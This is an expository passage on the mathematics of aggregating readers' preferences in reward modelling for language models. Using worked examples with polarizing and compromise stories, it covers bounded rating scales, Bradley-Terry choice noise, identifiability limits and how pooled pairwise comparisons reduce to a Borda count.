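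Research on language models includes a milder kind of rescaling. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) objects to ordinary rating scales because a 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than a 5. Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much they would pay for the better of two responses, and suggest dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This changes nothing important for one person, but across several people it determines how much each person's enjoyment counts. If readers stated exact utilities for P and C alone, dividing by each reader's standard deviation would put every reader's two numbers exactly two standard deviations apart, and the majority would win again. With many stories per reader, the adjustment could correct for people who habitually use large or small numbers, but it would also shrink the numbers of anyone who really feels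 more strongly.

### The case for a bound

The wide scale and the stretched one are both forms of range voting, in which voters score every option within fixed limits and the highest total wins. *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato, 2014) compares it with a rule that adds up scores without limits. One property that distinguishes range voting is that it has no "minority overrides". A rule has this flaw if a single voter can always change the outcome, according to *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a summary on a website that promotes the method.

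When 100 readers report their exact utilities, P beats C by 230 to 100. But if one reader who dislikes P reports −132 instead of −1, P's total falls to 99 and C wins. With marks from 1 to 5, one reader in 100 can move a story's average by at most 0.04. A bound therefore protects the result against a single extreme report, whether it comes from a grudge, a joke or a typing error.

The wide scale gives less protection against exaggeration by a group. P leads C by 3.46 to 3.2, but a reader who prefers C can give P a 1 instead of 2.8 and C a 5 instead of 3.2, and eight such readers are enough to put C ahead. If P's enthusiasts respond by giving C a 1, and everyone else exaggerates too, the averages become 2.2 for P and 3.8 for C, as on the stretched scale.

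*Preference intensity representation* analyses this problem for strategic voters. In large elections, two rules that add up scores are equivalent if they allow the same extreme ballots, so the marks in between make no difference. This result doesn't hold for small electorates, and an earlier paper, *Overstating*, finds that voters in small groups need not exaggerate. People paid to rate stories may also have little interest in which one wins, so their marks could carry more information than those of strategic voters. Fans campaigning for a favourite author are more like the voters in the model.

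Advocates of range voting don't always consider it a fault when the majority's choice loses. The Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* argues that when a majority slightly prefers one candidate and a minority scores the other much higher, a win for the minority's candidate may even be desirable. P's win on the wide scale is such a case. The majority can still prevent it by using the ends of the scale. If more than half of the readers give C a 5 and P a 1, C wins however the others rate them.

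How much harm a bounded scale does depends on whether the enthusiasm it cuts off is real. If the enthusiasts value P at 2 and just describe it in stronger terms than other people would, P's average utility is −0.1, so C should win, as it does on the bounded scale. If they value P at 10, choosing C leaves readers worse off by an average of 1.3 units each than choosing P would. The ratings are identical in both cases, so a developer who has only the ratings can't tell which work should win.

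## How a pairwise choice loses the strength of liking

On a five-point scale, a reader can at least give a higher mark to a story they like a lot than to one they like a little. A reader who picks one of two stories has only two possible answers. Someone who values P 9 units more than C answers "P", and so does someone who barely prefers P. A large pool of choices can still preserve some of the difference in strength, because people sometimes pick the story they like less, and they do so more often when their preference is weak.

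### The win rate and the average difference

The Bradley-Terry model appeared earlier as the formula that a developer fits to everyone's choices together. It can also describe a single reader:

probability that a reader chooses A over B = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))).

Here u(A) and u(B) are that reader's own utilities, and σ is again the logistic curve. The *choice sharpness* β measures how consistently the reader picks the story they prefer. A reader who values A 2 units more than B chooses it 55% of the time if β is 0.1, 88% of the time if β is 1, and practically always if β is 10. Gölz and colleagues assume that people differ in their utilities but share the same β. The calculations below use the same assumption.

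L is the difference between a reader's utility for P and their utility for C. If each choice comes from a different reader picked at random, P's *win rate* against C is the mean of σ(βL) over all readers. A reward model fitted to this one pair gives P the higher reward if the win rate is above one half, but P has the higher average utility if the mean of L is above zero. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that these two tests can give opposite answers because σ is curved. They study leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes, but the algebra is the same for stories.

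In the two-story example, L is +9 for 30% of readers and −2 for 70%, so its mean is 1.3 and P should win. Whether it does depends on β:

| β | Enthusiasts choosing P | Other readers choosing P | P's win rate | Ratio of gain to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 45% | 53% | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 40% | 54% | 3.6 |
| 0.44 | 98% | 29% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 12% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Perfectly sharp | 100% | 0% | 30% | 1 |

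The last column shows how far enthusiasts' choices of P rise above 50%, divided by how far the other readers' choices of P fall below it. P wins when this ratio is above 7/3. The ratio was 4.5 with exact utilities, but perfectly sharp choices reduce it to 1, which makes the outcome a majority vote. C wins once β rises above about 0.44. At β = 1, the fitted reward for P is 0.48 lower than the reward for C, even though readers value P 1.3 units more on average.

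The threshold of 0.44 depends on the units of utility, since halving every utility and doubling β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. On the 0-to-1 scale that Gölz and colleagues use, the threshold is about 4.8.

A reader's choice between two stories depends only on the difference between their utilities for that reader, so adding a constant to all of a reader's utilities changes none of their choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this is a reason to use a weighted sum of readers' utilities, of which the average is the natural case. A weighted sum ranks stories in the same order whatever constant is added to each reader's utilities, and under mild conditions no other way of combining utilities does. If a developer instead ranked stories by how much the least satisfied reader enjoyed them, the ranking could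 depend on constants that choices can't reveal.

### Why less consistent readers reveal more

A perfectly consistent enthusiast always chooses P, whether they value it 9 units more than C or only 1. When enthusiasts choose less consistently, at β = 0.1, about 711 in a thousand would choose P if the difference were 9 and about 525 if it were 1, so the totals reflect how strongly they like it.

Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. If it were exactly straight, the win rate would be one half plus β/4 times the mean of L, and the pooled choices would always favour the story with the higher average utility. For example, if readers chose P with probability 1/2 + L/20, enthusiasts would pick it 95% of the time and the others 40% of the time. The win rate would be 56.5%, which exceeds one half by 0.065, the mean of L (1.3) divided by 20. Gölz and colleagues trace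 this idea to earlier work by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each voter votes for a single option with a probability equal to their utility for it. The expected number of votes for an option then equals its total utility, although no voter states a utility.

The actual curve flattens as β × L grows. At β = 1, an enthusiast already chooses P more than 99.9% of the time, so greater enthusiasm can barely raise that rate. If the enthusiasts valued P at only 5.7, the two stories would have equal average utility, and P would win 38.1% of comparisons. Raising their utility to 10 increases P's average by 1.3, but its win rate only to 38.3%.

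When β is very high, readers almost always choose the work they like more, so P wins if the median reader prefers it. As β approaches zero, the result comes to depend on the mean of L instead. For P against C, L has a median of −2 and a mean of 1.3, and P wins only when β is below 0.44. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, with three responses and two equal groups of people, the response with the highest average utility comes second at β = 1 but first if people become half as consistent.

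Inconsistent choices carry information about strength of preference only if people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If readers instead clicked the wrong button 10% of the time however strongly they felt, P would win 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of comparisons, whether its enthusiasts valued it 9 units or 1 unit more than C.

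It also assumes that differences in consistency mean the same thing for every reader. The formula uses only the product of β and L, so a reader with an L of 9 and a β of 0.1 makes the same choices as a reader with an L of 0.9 and a β of 1. If enthusiasts are more erratic than other readers, their choices will understate how much they enjoy P, even where the curve is nearly straight. Using the same β for everyone removes this problem only by assumption, much as using a shared scale of utility did earlier.

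Noisy choices also require more data, because P's lead over 50% is small. At β = 0.1, a developer would need about 1,240 comparisons before that lead reached twice its standard error, and at β = 0.01, about 95,000. β is a property of the readers, so a developer can influence it only indirectly. In this model, training annotators to judge more consistently could turn P's win into a loss.

### Wide splits that do no harm

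A story can divide its readers sharply and still beat a compromise when it should. Suppose that the differences L are symmetric about their mean m, so for every reader whose difference is m + t there is another whose difference is m − t. Together, these two readers favour P if their probabilities of choosing it add up to more than 1:

σ(β(m + t)) + σ(β(m − t)) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), this is the same as σ(β(m + t)) > σ(β(t − m)). The logistic curve always rises, so the inequality holds exactly when m + t > t − m, which means when m is positive, whatever the size of t. Every such pair of readers then averages more than one half, and so does the whole pool.

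Suppose half of readers value story Q at 8 and the other half at −4. Its average is 2, compared with 1 for C. The differences between Q and C are +7 and −5, symmetric about their mean of 1. Q wins 52.3% of comparisons at β = 0.1 and 50.3% at β = 1, so it correctly ranks above C in both cases, even though half the readers strongly dislike it.

But the margin at β = 1 is very thin. If every reader valued Q exactly 1 unit more than C, Q would win 73% of the time. Shirali and colleagues show, by approximating σ around the average difference, that the win rate generally moves closer to 50% the more this difference varies between readers. A developer would need about 120,000 comparisons for Q's lead to reach twice the standard error. If choices were perfectly sharp, each half of the readers would always vote for its own favourite, and Q and C would tie.

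A tie of this kind requires readers to fall into two groups with nobody in between. If the differences instead followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, perfectly sharp readers would choose Q about 54% of the time. Readers would still disagree very widely, but some would be close to indifferent, and a small rise in Q's average utility would lead more of them to choose it.

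Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result that holds for any number of options. They treat each option's utility as an average plus a random departure that varies from person to person. If the departures are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a further condition rules out ties like the one above, the ranking learned from pooled choices matches the ranking by average utility. Normal and uniform distributions qualify. The result again follows from symmetry, because the difference between two independent departures with the same distribution is symmetric about zero.

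This theorem does not apply to P and C, because a polarizing story's utilities are by definition more spread out than a compromise's. But when only two stories are compared, their spreads can be quite different as long as the differences between their utilities are symmetric. If everyone values the compromise equally, this symmetry depends only on the polarizing story. A pairwise choice is then fair to the polarizing story if it has as many admirers as detractors, and the admirers are as far above its average utility as the detractors are below.

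### A few ardent readers

Story P fails this test. Its enthusiasts are 7.7 units above its average and make up 30% of readers, while the others are 3.3 units below. To see what such lopsidedness does, one can add the next term to the approximation of the logistic curve:

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48.

Averaging over readers gives

win rate ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) × mean of L − (β³/48) × mean of L³.

The first correction to one half favors the work with the higher average utility. The second has the opposite sign whenever the mean of L³ has the same sign as the mean of L. Cubing keeps a number's sign but magnifies large values far more than small ones, so the readers with the strongest feelings dominate the mean of L³. For P against C, this mean is 0.3 × 729 − 0.7 × 8, or about 213, and nearly all of it comes from the enthusiasts.

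At β = 0.1 the formula gives a win rate of 52.8%, which matches the exact figure. But it predicts that P starts to lose at β = 0.27, while the true threshold is 0.44. The approximation is poor once β × L is much above 1, and an enthusiast's β × L is almost 4 at the true threshold. The formula is more useful for finding the direction of the error than its size. If two stories have the same average utility, the middle term is zero and only the cubes remain. A story with a few passionate admirers then loses to the compromise, and a story with a few passionate detractors beats it.

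In a small example of the first case from Shirali and colleagues, people judge summaries of different lengths. One third of them value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long summary averages 1.33 and the medium one averages 1. But only a third of people prefer the long summary to the medium one, by 3 units, while the rest prefer the medium one by 1 unit. At β = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of direct comparisons with the long one. If people always chose the summary they valued more, it would win 67%.

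The argument also applies when strong preferences come from need rather than taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, mostly students from high-income families. Most of these wealthier students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The poorer students may depend on that information to learn how they can afford college. Training on pooled choices leads the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the minority. The researchers note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, so they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count in full.

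In the second case, choice data favour the divisive work too much. An example is the reversed case from the discussion of cutting off dislike, where 30% of readers value the polarizing story at −10 and its average is 1.3 below the compromise's. The difference between the two stories' values has changed sign for every reader, so each reader's chance of choosing the polarizing story is now 1 minus what it was for P. The polarizing story wins 62% of comparisons at β = 1, and 70% if readers always choose the story they value more. The compromise wins only if readers are fairly inconsistent, with β below 0.44.

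The group that suffers can be much smaller. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer one response to its rival, valuing it at 1 instead of 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive:

| Response | Utility for 90% of people | Utility for 10% of people | Average utility | Win rate at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | 56% |
| Inoffensive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% |

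The majority chooses the divisive response with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and the minority almost never chooses it, so its win rate is 0.9 × 0.62, or 56%. (Shirali and colleagues report 53%, because their measure also counts each response's comparison with itself as a tie.) If the minority valued the response at −100, its average utility would fall to −9.1, but its win rate would still be 56%, because they already reject it almost every time and a pairwise choice gives them no way to object more strongly.

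Training on pairwise choices penalizes some polarizing stories and favors others. A difficult novel that a minority adores and most people find slightly tedious will do worse than it should against a compromise, while a cruel comic story that most people find slightly funnier than the alternative, but a few find deeply upsetting, will do better than it should. The two stories could have the same variance in utility, so predicting the error requires knowing whether a story's admirers or its detractors feel more strongly.

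### Different readers, identical choices

A developer who suspected such an error might hope to correct it with a better training method or more data. Pooled choices do not contain enough information for that. Consider two populations of perfectly consistent readers:

| Population | Difference (P − C) for 30% | Difference (P − C) for 70% | Mean difference | P's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +9 | −2 | +1.3 | 30% |
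| Second | +1 | −2 | −1.1 | 30% |

P has the higher average utility in the first population, and C does in the second. But in both, each recorded choice has a 30% chance of favouring P, independently of the others. The two datasets are therefore statistically identical, however large they are, so no method can reliably tell from the choices alone whether P or C has the higher average utility.

Noise separates these two populations, because at β = 1 P wins 38% of comparisons in the first and 30% in the second. But suppose every reader in a third population values C 0.475 units more than P. At β = 1, each of them chooses P 38.3% of the time, which matches P's win rate in the first population. So the developer still can't tell a public with a passionate minority from a public of identical readers who mildly prefer C. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula describes the identical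 readers. Gölz and colleagues call the single person whose utilities best explain everybody's choices a "mythical" user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general statement for the case where people always choose the option they value more. Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, any method that doesn't know who made each choice and always produces the same ranking from the same data will, for some population, rank the options differently than average utility would. Their proof uses one option that everybody values at 0 and a second that divides people into equal halves, who value it at 3 and −1 in one population and at 1 and −3 in another. Each option wins half the time in both populations, so the method must give the same ranking for both, but the second option's average utility is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second.

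Gölz and colleagues show that the noise in people's choices need not reveal how strongly they like each work, even if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. In their construction, a minority values one special work at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values the special work at 0 and each of the others at some small amount. They choose the size of the minority so that every work wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. If β is 5 and the small amount is 0.1, for example, the minority has to be about 20% of the population. The special work's average utility is then 0.20 and every other work's is 0.08, but the data look like fair coin tosses. Since relabelling the works would produce the same data, no method can identify the special one except by guessing.

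This argument requires that each person make only one comparison. If each person made several, a developer might notice that some people keep choosing the same work. Gölz and colleagues extend their result to several comparisons per person, but only for methods that, like many standard voting rules, rarely select a work that loses to every rival.

Shirali and colleagues prove a version for any continuous choice model, so the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the logistic curve. One of their proofs works by dilution. If all the readers of P and C felt ten times as strongly, and nine indifferent readers were added for each original one, the average difference would still be 1.3, but 90% of the choices would be coin tosses. Repeating the process brings the data arbitrarily close to pure coin tossing. The same is true of a population that prefers C on average, so no number of choices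 fixed in advance is enough to tell the two populations apart. Unlike the construction by Gölz and colleagues, this proof needs utilities that can grow without limit.

These worst-case theorems prove that some population would mislead any method, but they don't estimate how often real readers are like that. If a developer had good reason to think that readers' differences in utility between two stories were roughly symmetric, the pooled choices would be a sound guide to which story had the higher average utility. But the developer would have to learn this from something other than the choices. Shirali and colleagues show that with anonymous data, most practical learning methods can't reliably estimate even the variance of readers' differences, let alone their skew.

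Large collections of choices often have close to one comparison per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. About 90,000 people cast those votes, fewer than three each on average. Asking the same person to judge the same pair repeatedly would provide some of the missing information, but so few votes per person leave little room for repetition.

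## How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons among many stories, and each story gets a single reward that has to account for its results against all the others. When P and C were the only two stories, the one that won more of their direct comparisons got the higher reward. In a larger pool, each story's record against the other stories also counts, so the one that loses most of the direct comparisons can still get the higher reward.

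Suppose a developer draws pairs of works evenly from a *comparison pool*, asks a random reader to choose from each pair, and fits one Bradley-Terry reward per work without recording who made which choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the rewards rank the works by their *Borda count*, which is a work's average win rate against works drawn from the pool. The name comes from elections in which voters rank the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every rival a voter places lower. The theorem assumes that the reward model can give any reward to any work, which a neural network trained on a finite dataset can only approximate.

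### Why total wins decide the order

When a reader picks A over B, raising r(A) makes that choice more probable. The slope of log σ(r(A) − r(B)) as r(A) changes is 1 − σ(r(A) − r(B)), the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. An expected win therefore pushes r(A) up only slightly and a surprising one pushes it up a lot, while losses push it down in the same way. At the best fit these pushes cancel for every work, which gives

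sum over rivals c of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = sum over rivals c of A's win rate against c.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if A meets each rival once, and the right side is the number A wins on average.

To get from here to a ranking, add one half to both sides, as if A also met itself and tied. The left side becomes S(r(A)), where

S(t) = sum over all works c in the pool of σ(t − r(c)).

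S is now the same function for every work and always rises with t, so a work with more wins on the right side must have a higher reward on the left. The right side is the Borda count times the number of works, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps a work that always wins from getting an infinite reward. The penalty adds another rising term to S, so the argument still holds.

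The condition fixes each work's total number of wins but not its win rate against any particular rival. In an example from the same paper, a divisive work competes with an agreeable one and a plain one:

| Work | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 10 for 60% of readers, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Agreeable | 3 for 90% of readers, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

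The divisive work has more than twice the average utility of either rival, and 60% of readers prefer it to each of them. If the pool contained only the divisive and agreeable works, the divisive one would get the higher reward. But 90% of readers prefer the agreeable work to the plain one, and this large win puts the agreeable work first overall. The fitted model predicts a 46% win rate for the divisive work against the agreeable one, although the true rate is 60%. All three predicted win rates are wrong by about 14 percentage points, but the errors cancel when each work's win rates are added.

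The same thing happens without a reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer trains the language model directly on the recorded choices. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

### Each reader's percentile

The Borda count averages win rates over rivals, and each win rate is itself an average over readers. Siththaranjan and colleagues reverse the order of averaging. Take one reader who always chooses the work they value more. The share of the pool that a work beats with this reader, counting ties as half, is the work's percentile in the reader's own ranking. Averaging over readers gives

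Borda count of a work = mean over readers of F(utility),

where F(u) is the share of the pool that the reader values below u. This has the same form as the earlier scoring rules, with each reader's own cumulative distribution function as g. If readers choose less consistently, each rival contributes a probability between 0 and 1, which blurs the percentile but leaves it with the same two limits.

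No work can rise above the 100th percentile, so F must flatten out at the top. How soon it does so depends on how much the works in the pool differ. Suppose every reader's utilities for the pool follow a bell curve centred on 0:

| Standard deviation of the pool | P's percentile for enthusiasts | P's percentile for other readers | P's Borda count | C's Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
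| 2 | 100 | 31 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 98 | 42 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 84 | 46 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

With a standard deviation of 2, a story that an enthusiast values at 4 is at the 98th percentile, and raising its value to 10 adds only two percentile points. The other readers value P at −1 and C at 1. Those values span the densest part of the pool, so each of these readers ranks P 38 percentile points below C. P has the higher Borda count only if the standard deviation is above about 4.6, because the pool then contains enough extreme stories for enthusiasts' rankings to reflect how much they prefer P to most stories.

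The bell curve also determines whether disagreement lowers or raises a story's score. Suppose every reader values a story at 2, which puts it at the 84th percentile of the pool with a standard deviation of 2. If half of the readers instead value it at 6 and the other half at −2, its average utility is still 2, but its Borda count drops from 0.84 to 0.58. The count drops because far more rival stories lie between −2 and 2 than between 2 and 6. For a story that starts at −2, the same split raises the Borda count from 0.16 to 0.42. In a pool of this shape, an even split always hurts a story whose average is above the middle and helps one whose average is below it.

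Pooling comparisons can penalize a polarizing story even when direct comparison does not. Story Q, which half of the readers valued at 8 and the other half at −4, did at least as well as C when readers compared the two directly. Against the bell-shaped pool with a standard deviation of 2, however, Q's Borda count is 0.51 and C's is 0.69. The differences between Q and C were symmetric, but the reward now depends on how each compares with all the other stories, most of which are close to C.

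### Devoted minorities and crowded pools

The clearest case is a work that a share p of readers rank above everything else in a large pool and the rest rank below everything. It is at the 100th percentile for the first group and at 0 for the second, so its Borda count is p. If a compromise has an average percentile of q (as a fraction, and no longer the share of enthusiasts as in the rating-scale formula), the polarizing work wins only if

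p > q.

This condition doesn't depend on how strongly readers feel. A work that 30% of readers adore loses to any compromise above the 30th percentile, even if those readers would give up every other story in the pool to keep it.

P's other readers dislike it only mildly, so they would not put it last. If they place it at percentile r, its Borda count is p + (1 − p)r, and the condition becomes p > (q − r)/(1 − r). In the pool with a standard deviation of 2, q is 0.69 and r is 0.31, so enthusiasts would have to make up 55% of readers, compared with 18% under exact utilities.

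A compromise can have a high q without being much better than other works. For example, a pool of 100 stories might contain 80 worth between 0.90 and 0.99 to every reader, 10 worth more than C and 10 worth less than 0.89. If C is worth 1 to everybody, it beats 90 of them. If a revision lowered its value to 0.89, it would beat only 10. A polarizing story that some readers rank first and the rest rank last would need more than 90% of readers to rank it first to beat the original version of C, but just over 10% to beat the revised one. If the works were compared by average utility instead, and enthusiasts valued the polarizing story at 10 and others at −1, it would need about 18% of readers to be enthusiasts to beat the original and about 17% to beat the revision.

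Samples that one language model writes for the same prompt may well be similar enough that small improvements nearly everyone notices, such as a smoother opening paragraph, would move a compromise piece ahead of many rivals at once.

One could try to help polarizing works by giving extra points for first places, but anonymous choices don't contain the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two pairs of readers:

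| | First reader's ranking | Second reader's ranking | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Y, X, W | W, X, Y | X |
| Second pair | X, Y, W | W, Y, X | Y |

In both cases, each work wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. Without the readers' identities, the two datasets look the same, although X is everyone's second choice in one and some readers' first choice and others' last choice in the other. Among voting rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it can be calculated from pooled win rates.

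Readers can also manipulate a Borda count. A reader choosing only between P and C has no way to exaggerate, but in a pool, a reader who wants C to win can choose every other story over P, including ones they like less. If the 70% who prefer C all did this in the pool with a standard deviation of 2, P's Borda count would fall from 0.52 to 0.30. Some other rules remove this incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies one called random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen participant's preferences decide the outcome. Under this rule, P would win 30% of the time.

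### A simulated test and three summaries

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked their theorem on simulated choices. Each work has a number a between 0 and 1, and readers belong to one of two equal groups. Both groups value a work at a if a is below 0.8. From 0.8 upwards, one group values it at 2a and the other at 0. The average utility is therefore a for every work, but the two groups disagree about the top fifth of the pool.

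Take one work just below the boundary and one above it:

| Work | Average utility | Percentile in the group that values divisive works | Percentile in the other group | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.79 | 0.79 | 79 | 99 | 0.89 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 0.50 |

The readers who value the work at 0.9 get 1.8 from it, more than twice what they get from the other work, but this raises it by only 11 percentile points. The second group ranks it at the 10th percentile, tied for last with all the other divisive works. Even the work at a = 1, which has the highest average utility in the pool, has a Borda count of only 0.55, so every undivisive work with a utility between 0.45 and 0.8 ranks above it. When the researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to the simulated choices, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

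The simulation is a favourable setting for the theorem because it has plenty of choices and a simple pool. It confirms that the fitting procedure behaves as the algebra predicts, but it doesn't measure how often real stories divide readers so sharply.

Shirali and colleagues call a similar effect "mediocrity promotion". Their example is the earlier one of long, medium and short summaries, where the medium summary narrowly beat the long one despite its lower average utility. If each summary is equally common in the pool and a comparison with itself counts as a tie, the Borda counts are:

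| Summary | Average utility | Borda count at β = 1 | Borda count with perfectly sharp choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.33 | 0.499 | 0.444 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.502 | 0.611 |
| Short | 1.33 | 0.499 | 0.444 |

Medium summaries come first in both cases, but at β = 1 they win only 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths. A developer would need about 99,000 such comparisons before the win rate exceeded 50% by twice its standard error. If β fell below about 0.96, medium summaries would come last. The example shows that the effect can occur under ordinary Bradley-Terry choices, but it becomes large only when people choose much more consistently.

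### Works that divide readers more than others

The learned ranking matches average utility if every work's utilities vary around its average independently and in the same way, barring distributions that produce ties. Under these conditions, if A has a higher average than B, A is at least as likely as B to beat any third work, and more likely to beat B than to lose to it. Adding up these comparisons gives A the higher Borda count.

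A polarizing work varies more than its rivals, and in a pool this can cost it the higher reward even if its own distribution is perfectly symmetric. Suppose that the rivals in the pool average 0, with a standard deviation of 3 across readers, and that all utilities are normally distributed and independent. If choices are perfectly sharp, a work's win rate against these rivals is

Φ(m/√(s² + 9)),

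where m is the work's average utility, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The win rate depends on the average lead divided by the combined spread. A work with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 beats these rivals 58% of the time. A work with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 beats them 59% of the time and so gets the higher reward, even though the first work wins 54% of their direct comparisons. If the first work had a standard deviation of only 3, it would beat the rivals 68% of the time.

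### The pool as part of the verdict

Changing the stories in the pool changes a work's percentile without changing how much anyone enjoys it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of people are equally common and there are three possible responses:

| Response | Utility for type A | Utility for type B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
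| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average but divides people most. At β = 1, it wins 50.2% of its comparisons with the first. Against the third response, which everyone values equally, the first wins 57% and the second only 52%. Adding more copies of the third response to the pool therefore helps the first more than the second. With equal numbers of the first two responses, the first gets the higher reward once the third makes up more than about 3.7% of the pool. Collecting more choices from that pool would not restore the second response's lead, because the Borda counts themselves have changed.

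The margins in this example are below a thousandth, and the researchers picked the utilities to make the reversal easy to see. They also looked for reversals in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers grouped people by political leaning and estimated each group's utility for every answer. With an evenly distributed pool, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving 20% of the pool's weight between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

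That result shows how sensitive the rule can be to realistic numbers, but it is weak evidence about enjoyment. The researchers used a model of choice to infer utilities from how often each group gave each answer, and nobody reported how strongly they felt. Answering a survey about one's own next car also differs from judging a story that everyone has to read.

The theorem carries over to an uneven pool, with common works counting for more in the average, if the developer draws both works in each pair independently from the pool. It doesn't carry over to other ways of choosing pairs. In the earlier example of the divisive, agreeable and plain works, the divisive work gets a higher reward than the agreeable one if the developer compares those two more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. The fit then matches readers' 60% preference for the divisive work more closely and the other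 two win rates less closely.

It also matters whether the pool resembles what the language model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traces the most severe losses of average utility under RLHF to a mismatch between the distribution the comparisons came from and the model that training starts from. For example, a developer who collects comparisons of published novels and then trains a model that writes flash fiction would be ranking the model's stories by how they compare with novels.

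### A compromise that the Borda count misses

Although percentiles often favour a compromise, they can also favour a divisive work that gives less enjoyment. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, construct such a case for a model that must use one strategy for three different queries. The arithmetic is the same if one replaces queries with readers and strategies with works. These utilities fit their construction:

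| Work | First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's favourite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Third reader's favourite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The compromise gives the most enjoyment, but it is nobody's first choice. The first two readers each prefer the majority's favourite to it by only 0.1, while the third prefers the compromise by 0.5. But the two works are one place apart in each reader's ranking, so the two small preferences outweigh the large one.

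This agrees with the condition p > q. The majority's favourite is at the top for two thirds of readers and at the bottom for the rest, so p is 2/3. The compromise is in the middle of everyone's ranking, so q is 1/2, and the polarizing work wins. The Borda count favours a compromise over a polarizing work when the compromise ranks high in the pool and the polarizing work has too few admirers, regardless of which gives more enjoyment.

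### Good fits and majority choices

A good fit between the rewards and the recorded choices does not show that the readers agree, or that the rewards follow average utility. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the condition for a perfect fit. Each work must have a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). With three works, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must therefore equal the odds of A over C.

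The divisive, agreeable and plain works fail this test. The odds of choosing divisive over agreeable are 1.5 and those of agreeable over plain are 9, so the odds of divisive over plain should be 13.5, but they are 1.5. The three summaries pass the test at β = 1, where the odds are 1.013 for medium over long, 1 for long over short, and 1.013 for medium over short. A single Bradley-Terry reward therefore describes the pooled choices perfectly, even though the readers belong to three groups with different tastes and the reward ranks the summary with the lowest average utility first.

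Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a perfect fit. If the winner and loser of each recorded pair are drawn independently, a work's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as a winner and how often it appears as a loser. A developer can arrange this by taking winners from one generator and losers from a worse one. The labels then reflect which generator wrote the story, so the good fit is not evidence that readers agree. When choices don't fit the model, the rewards match the observed win rates as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence, with more weight on the pairs that the developer compares more often.

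A different criticism of the Borda count is that it can reject a work that a majority prefers to every rival. This happened to the divisive work, which 60% of readers preferred in both comparisons. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this rarely matters in practice because developers usually pay for only one judgement per pair. They prove that if every pair in the pool has exactly one judgement, a work that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward.

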